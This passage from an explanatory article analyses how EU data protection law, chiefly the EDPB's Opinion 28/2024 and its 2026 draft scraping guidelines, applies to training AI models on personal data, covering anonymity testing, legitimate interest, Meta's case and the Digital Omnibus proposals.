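Developers choose high values to preserve accuracy. The noise hides rare details, some of which are useful. According to Carlini and colleagues, leading language models did not use the technique in 2020 because it reduced accuracy and lengthened training. Brännvall and colleagues report that a strict limit often still makes large models' predictions too imprecise. When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy, and it had only one billion parameters.

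A second difficulty is that VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people. Someone who appears in a single sequence gets the full protection, but someone mentioned on hundreds of web pages gets much less. The GDPR protects people, so a regulator would need to know how many records one person might have in the training data. This is very hard to establish for web data, whereas a hospital can group its records by patient.

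A strict differential privacy guarantee for each person would probably be the best available evidence of anonymity, particularly for published weights, because it also holds against attacks not yet invented. But the draft guidelines don't mention differential privacy, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said which values of ε are low enough.

### What a failed attack can prove

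Without such a guarantee, a developer has to rely mostly on failed attacks as evidence. Brännvall and colleagues argue that a failed attack means little unless the developer also reports how much leakage the test could have detected.

Suppose a membership inference test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, and a developer runs it on 1,000 training records. Even if the model leaks nothing, the test will flag one record on average, and two or three flags can easily occur by chance. Only four or more flags are clearly different from chance. If the model does expose two people and the test flags both, the total will still reach four only 26% of the time. In the other 74% of cases, the developer could report that it found no significant leakage.

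That assumes the attack catches every exposed record. If it catches half of them, about 12 people must be exposed before the test will reliably detect a problem. If it catches one in ten, the number rises to 67. Testing more records makes it possible to detect leakage that affects a smaller share of them, but it also increases the number of exposed people the test can miss.

An attack's average success rate can hide a much higher risk to individual records. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack identified 4% of training records overall but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove anonymity under the EDPB's test, because the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant for any data subject.

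They recommend first trying the test method on cases where the leakage is known. A developer can also plant artificial records in the training data, as easy to memorize as the most exposed real ones, and see how many the attack finds. If it misses most of them, its failure to find real records means very little. The developer has to do all this before deleting the training data. If someone asks for erasure after the data is gone, nobody can repeat the comparison for that person.

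Some models may not need such elaborate tests. Brännvall and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to release a simple statistical model with a handful of coefficients, calculated from several thousand patients' data. The model performs almost equally well on these patients and on new ones, so it probably retains very little about any individual. The researchers have asked the EDPB when such documentation would be enough without an attack test.

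## Legitimate interest and the consequences of unlawful training

Developers need a legal basis for training on personal data, whether or not the finished model is anonymous. Suppose a company scrapes public web pages to train a chatbot. One page is a forum post from 2012 in which a woman asks, under her own name, for advice about her debts. The company can't realistically ask her and millions of others for consent. The EDPB acknowledges this in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October. The company will probably rely on legitimate interest instead.

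In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB tells regulators to check that the company has assessed and documented three conditions:

1. The company or a third party has a legitimate interest.
2. Processing the personal data is necessary for that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

### The interest and the need for personal data

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely described, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example, so the company should pass this step easily. A vague wish to build AI for future products would probably fail. If a developer hasn't yet decided what a general-purpose model will be used for, the EDPB recommends in its draft that the developer at least explain the objective, such as whether it is commercial or scientific. Lawfulness may be harder to show, because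 the EDPB lists copyright infringement among the factors that can count against an interest.

Under the second step, the processing must help to achieve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to do so. If a model that involves no personal data would serve the purpose, using personal data is not necessary. The chatbot has to learn how people discuss money, but it probably doesn't need the woman's name. The company should consider replacing names with invented ones, using synthetic text or leaving out sites that mostly contain personal details.

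How good the alternative has to be is less clear. The EDPB refers to alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively", but in a footnote it quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice who thought in 2008 that an alternative only had to perform adequately. If filtering out names made the chatbot slightly worse, the company could keep the names under the first standard but not the second. Regulators will probably apply the first, since the EDPB uses similar wording in the draft guidelines.

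Lawyers have criticized what the Board expects of developers here. According to Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the Board admits in the draft that a developer may not know what it has collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it, but does not always adjust its requirements to reflect this. The criticism also applies to the necessity test, since it is hard to justify each kind of personal data in a collection that nobody has fully examined. The Board's best answer is that a company has to define what it collects, filter out what it doesn't need and explain why the rest is necessary, but doesn't have to justify every page. The Board also confirms in the draft that the law does not prohibit training on large volumes of data.

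### Weighing the company's interest against people's rights

The third step, usually the hardest, is to weigh the company's interest in building the chatbot against the woman's interest in controlling her data and her rights to privacy and data protection. Freedom of expression matters too, because people may censor themselves if they think companies are collecting everything they write.

The EDPB asks regulators to consider the nature of the data, the context and the likely consequences. Data about debts weighs heavily because financial data can reveal a lot about someone's private life. Scraping adds to the risk because it affects so many people and often collects data indiscriminately. Benefits also count, such as a chatbot giving people better access to information or education. A regulator should consider how likely each consequence is, which depends partly on whether the company has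 taken steps against misuse such as phishing or deepfakes.

The company also needs to assess the deployment phase, which may affect two groups of people. The chatbot might reveal the debts of the woman in the training data. A user might type in personal details without realizing that the company will use them to improve the model for everyone. The Board wants regulators to distinguish between the risks to the two groups.

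### What people can reasonably expect

People's reasonable expectations about the processing play a key role in the balancing test. Relevant factors include whether the data was public, where it came from, whether the person had any relationship with the company and whether they knew the data was online.

A privacy policy can inform people's expectations, but the EDPB does not consider it enough by itself to make a use of data reasonably expected. Otherwise, a company could make almost any use expected by announcing it. People whose data was scraped may never have heard of the company, let alone read its policy. Failing to inform people can still count against the company.

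The EDPB gives two examples in its draft. Someone who posts on an open platform can reasonably expect developers to use the post for AI training if the platform allows scraping and tells its users that it may happen. They would not reasonably expect this if the platform prohibits AI training and blocks scrapers, for instance with robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated programs should avoid. People are generally more likely to expect reuse of data they made public themselves.

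The woman's post is in between. She made it public, but hardly anyone in 2012 expected public posts to be used to train a chatbot. Recital 47 of the GDPR refers to what a person can expect "at the time and in the context of the collection". If the time of collection is the time of scraping, people's greater awareness of AI today helps the company's case. This seems somewhat unfair to someone who posted long ago and has forgotten the post, although its age could still count as part of the context.

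### Safeguards that can change the result

If people's rights seem to outweigh the company's interest, the company can add safeguards, which the Board calls mitigating measures. They count only if they go beyond what the law requires anyway. The company has to obey the law whatever the result of the balancing test, so doing so can't also earn it extra credit. The opinion includes these examples:

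| Already required by the GDPR | Possible extra safeguard |
|---|---|
| Letting people object for reasons relating to their situation, unless the company has compelling grounds to continue | An opt-out before training that requires no reasons |
| Erasing data if one of the grounds in Article 17 applies | Erasing data on request even if none applies |
| Giving people the information listed in Articles 13 and 14 | Publishing details of all datasets and collection criteria, or running a media campaign |

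The company could also wait between collecting the data and training on it, to give people time to opt out. It could exclude websites that are particularly intrusive or whose content could put people in danger. Once the chatbot is in use, output filters can stop it from revealing personal data. People could also report answers that contain their details, with the prompts that produced them, so that the company can reproduce the problem and try to fix it.

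An opt-out is a weaker safeguard for people whose data was scraped than for a company's own customers. People can opt out only if they know the company exists, and opting out after training may be too late. Excluding sources from scraping is probably more effective, because it also protects people who do not know about the scraping.

In the opinion, the EDPB lists respecting robots.txt as a possible mitigating measure when the necessity test doesn't already require it. In the 2026 draft, the EDPB places it under data minimization, the duty to collect only what is necessary. If the final version keeps this, a company will find it harder to count respecting robots.txt as a mitigating measure, because data minimization is already a legal duty.

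### How much certainty developers have

The technology industry group CCIA Europe welcomed the opinion as a step towards legal certainty in *EDPB Opinion on AI Data Processing* (2024). It read the opinion as confirming that developers can train models on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, which is correct only for developers who pass all three steps. The group also complained that the opinion left a lot of discretion to national regulators.

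This complaint is fair because two regulators could consider the same factors and still disagree about whether a chatbot's benefits outweigh the risks to people in its training data. The Board's best reply is that a general opinion can't settle a question that depends on which websites a company scraped and what it did with the data.

The draft guidelines provide somewhat more certainty. In one example, a developer of a text generator uses only freely accessible pages that people clearly made public themselves. It respects copyright, limits memorization, restricts harmful outputs, helps people exercise their rights and publishes its sources. The EDPB concludes that such a developer will generally pass the balancing test. In another example, a developer that collects voice recordings for a voice generator and takes no extra precautions can't rely on legitimate interest.

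The woman's own post might fit the first example, but a post by her brother-in-law about her debts would not. Large web collections contain a lot of text people wrote about others, so few developers are likely to match the example fully.

### Sensitive data in scraped pages

The draft also addresses the gap that the opinion left on special categories of data, such as data on health and religion. The Board relies on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines. The Court of Justice held that the ban on processing such data applies to a search engine operator within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator must respond when someone asks it to remove a link, but does not have to check every page in advance.

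The EDPB thinks this reasoning may apply to scraping for AI if the scraping is similar enough to what a search engine does, and the developer collects sensitive data only incidentally and can't reliably identify it beforehand. The developer must also filter its sources, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, test the model against privacy attacks and monitor the model's answers.

This compromise is practical, but the comparison with search engines is fairly weak. A search engine can remove a link within minutes, whereas a developer can't easily delete data from a trained model. It is also unclear how the compromise fits with the Court's stricter 2023 judgment on bulk collection. Developers will not know whether they can rely on the search engine case until the Court decides a case about AI training.

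### Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts

Meta's plan to train its models on public posts by adult users in the EU became an early test of the opinion. Meta had paused the plan in June 2024 at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which asked the Board for the opinion a few months later. Meta returned with a revised plan in 2025, and the Commission reviewed it and recommended changes. Meta then improved its notices, made its objection form easier to use and added measures to remove identifying details from the data. The Commission announced the outcome of its review on 21 May 2025. It did not stop the training, but it required Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards were working.

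A consumer organization in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop the training in court. On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction (case 15 UKl 2/25). It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found no equally effective, less intrusive alternative, because training requires large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymize in full.

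In the balancing test, the court referred to the EDPB's opinion and considered Meta's safeguards effective. Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could also find. It had announced its plans in 2024 and informed users through its apps, and users could object or make their posts private. The data would not include direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. The court recognized that posts might contain sensitive data or concern children and people without an account, but this did not change the result.

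The judgment shows that a company that trains on a very large dataset can pass the test. It is less helpful to the company in the chatbot example, which can't use an app to notify the people who wrote the scraped pages, or offer them a privacy setting. The court also made only a preliminary assessment, as is usual in urgent proceedings, and did not ask the Court of Justice for a ruling.

### If the training was unlawful

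According to the EDPB, a regulator that finds the company had no legal basis for training the chatbot can take measures including a fine, a temporary restriction on processing or an order to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. The regulator should consider the seriousness of the breach, the risks to people, the amount of personal data and what is technically and financially feasible. Retraining the model may be enough to fix the problem.

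The opinion does not automatically ban anyone from deploying an unlawfully trained model, although some press accounts said it did. National law can be stricter, and the Board mentions an Italian rule that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection law. Where no such rule applies, whether a company can use the model depends on who the user is and whether the model still contains personal data. The Board considers three scenarios.

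**The same company trains and deploys a model that contains personal data.** If a regulator orders the company to delete the data, the company can't keep using that data in the model. Without such an order, the regulator has to decide how far the unlawful training affects the deployment. If the company relies on legitimate interest again, the unlawful training counts in the new balancing test, for example because people would not expect a company to use data it should never have processed.

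**Another company deploys the model.** The developer and the deployer are each responsible for their own processing. A bank that obtains the chatbot model and runs it on its own servers should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The higher the risk to people in the training data, the more thorough the check should be. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the bank can't treat this declaration as proof. A small firm may find little information about how a developer trained its model. The opinion lets regulators expect less from such a firm if the risks are low, but doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

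**If the developer anonymizes the model before anyone deploys it**, the unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of using the model or of processing personal data that users enter. A regulator can still examine whether the model is really anonymous, and can penalize the training even if it is.

The last scenario encourages developers to remove personal data from their models, which protects people better than a fine alone. But a developer could train unlawfully, anonymize the model and keep most of the commercial benefit. The maximum fine for processing without a legal basis is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and some companies might consider this an acceptable cost.

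The incentive is probably weaker than it looks, because proving that a large language model is anonymous is difficult. A developer that plans to anonymize its model later also risks failing and having to erase it. The opinion is less clear about whether a regulator could order the erasure of a model that is anonymous. The Board refers to its general list of measures, which includes erasing the model, but an anonymous model contains no personal data to erase. If regulators can't order erasure, fines will have to be high enough to remove the benefit of breaking the law.

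### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that would address some of these questions. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes three changes to the GDPR that matter for AI models. Information would not be personal data for an organization that can't reasonably identify the person it relates to. A new Article 88c would confirm that developers and operators of AI can rely on legitimate interest. A new exception would cover sensitive data that unintentionally remains in training sets.

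The new definition could help a firm that downloads a model and has no means of identifying anyone in its training data. It would help the developer less, for the reasons that already apply after *EDPS v SRB*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change in a joint opinion. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Both bodies supported the article on legitimate interest, provided it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026).

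The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, changed course on that article during 2026. In April they rejected it in a draft. In September industry associations complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the latest draft mentioned legitimate interest for AI only in a recital, and that this did not give businesses enough certainty. The position the Council agreed on 21 October included the article again, as Article 88bis. The Council also kept the existing definition of personal data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, adds that the Council wants new rules on pseudonymization, with technical and legal guidance from the EDPB.

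Max Schrems's privacy organization, noyb, strongly objected. According to its *AI* (2026), the Council's text would make processing personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including old chats and data about people who were never customers of an AI company. This may be exaggerated. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the article allows processing on the basis of Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test. If courts continue to apply that test in full, the article will add little to Opinion 28/2024, under which the age of the data and a person's lack of any relationship with the company can count against a developer.

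The organization's argument about safeguards is stronger. It points out that the Council's text refers to the right to object and companies' general duty to comply with the GDPR, both of which would apply anyway. The EDPB likewise does not count measures as mitigation if the law already requires them. If the EDPB and the Supervisor wanted new safeguards in return for their support, these references do not provide them.

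None of these changes was law in early December 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a draft by two European Parliament committees that largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards for data subjects' rights. In LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a broad coalition urged lawmakers on 19 November not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification. Parliament is expected to agree its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission. Until any changes take effect, regulators will continue to apply the current GDPR, guided by the opinion.
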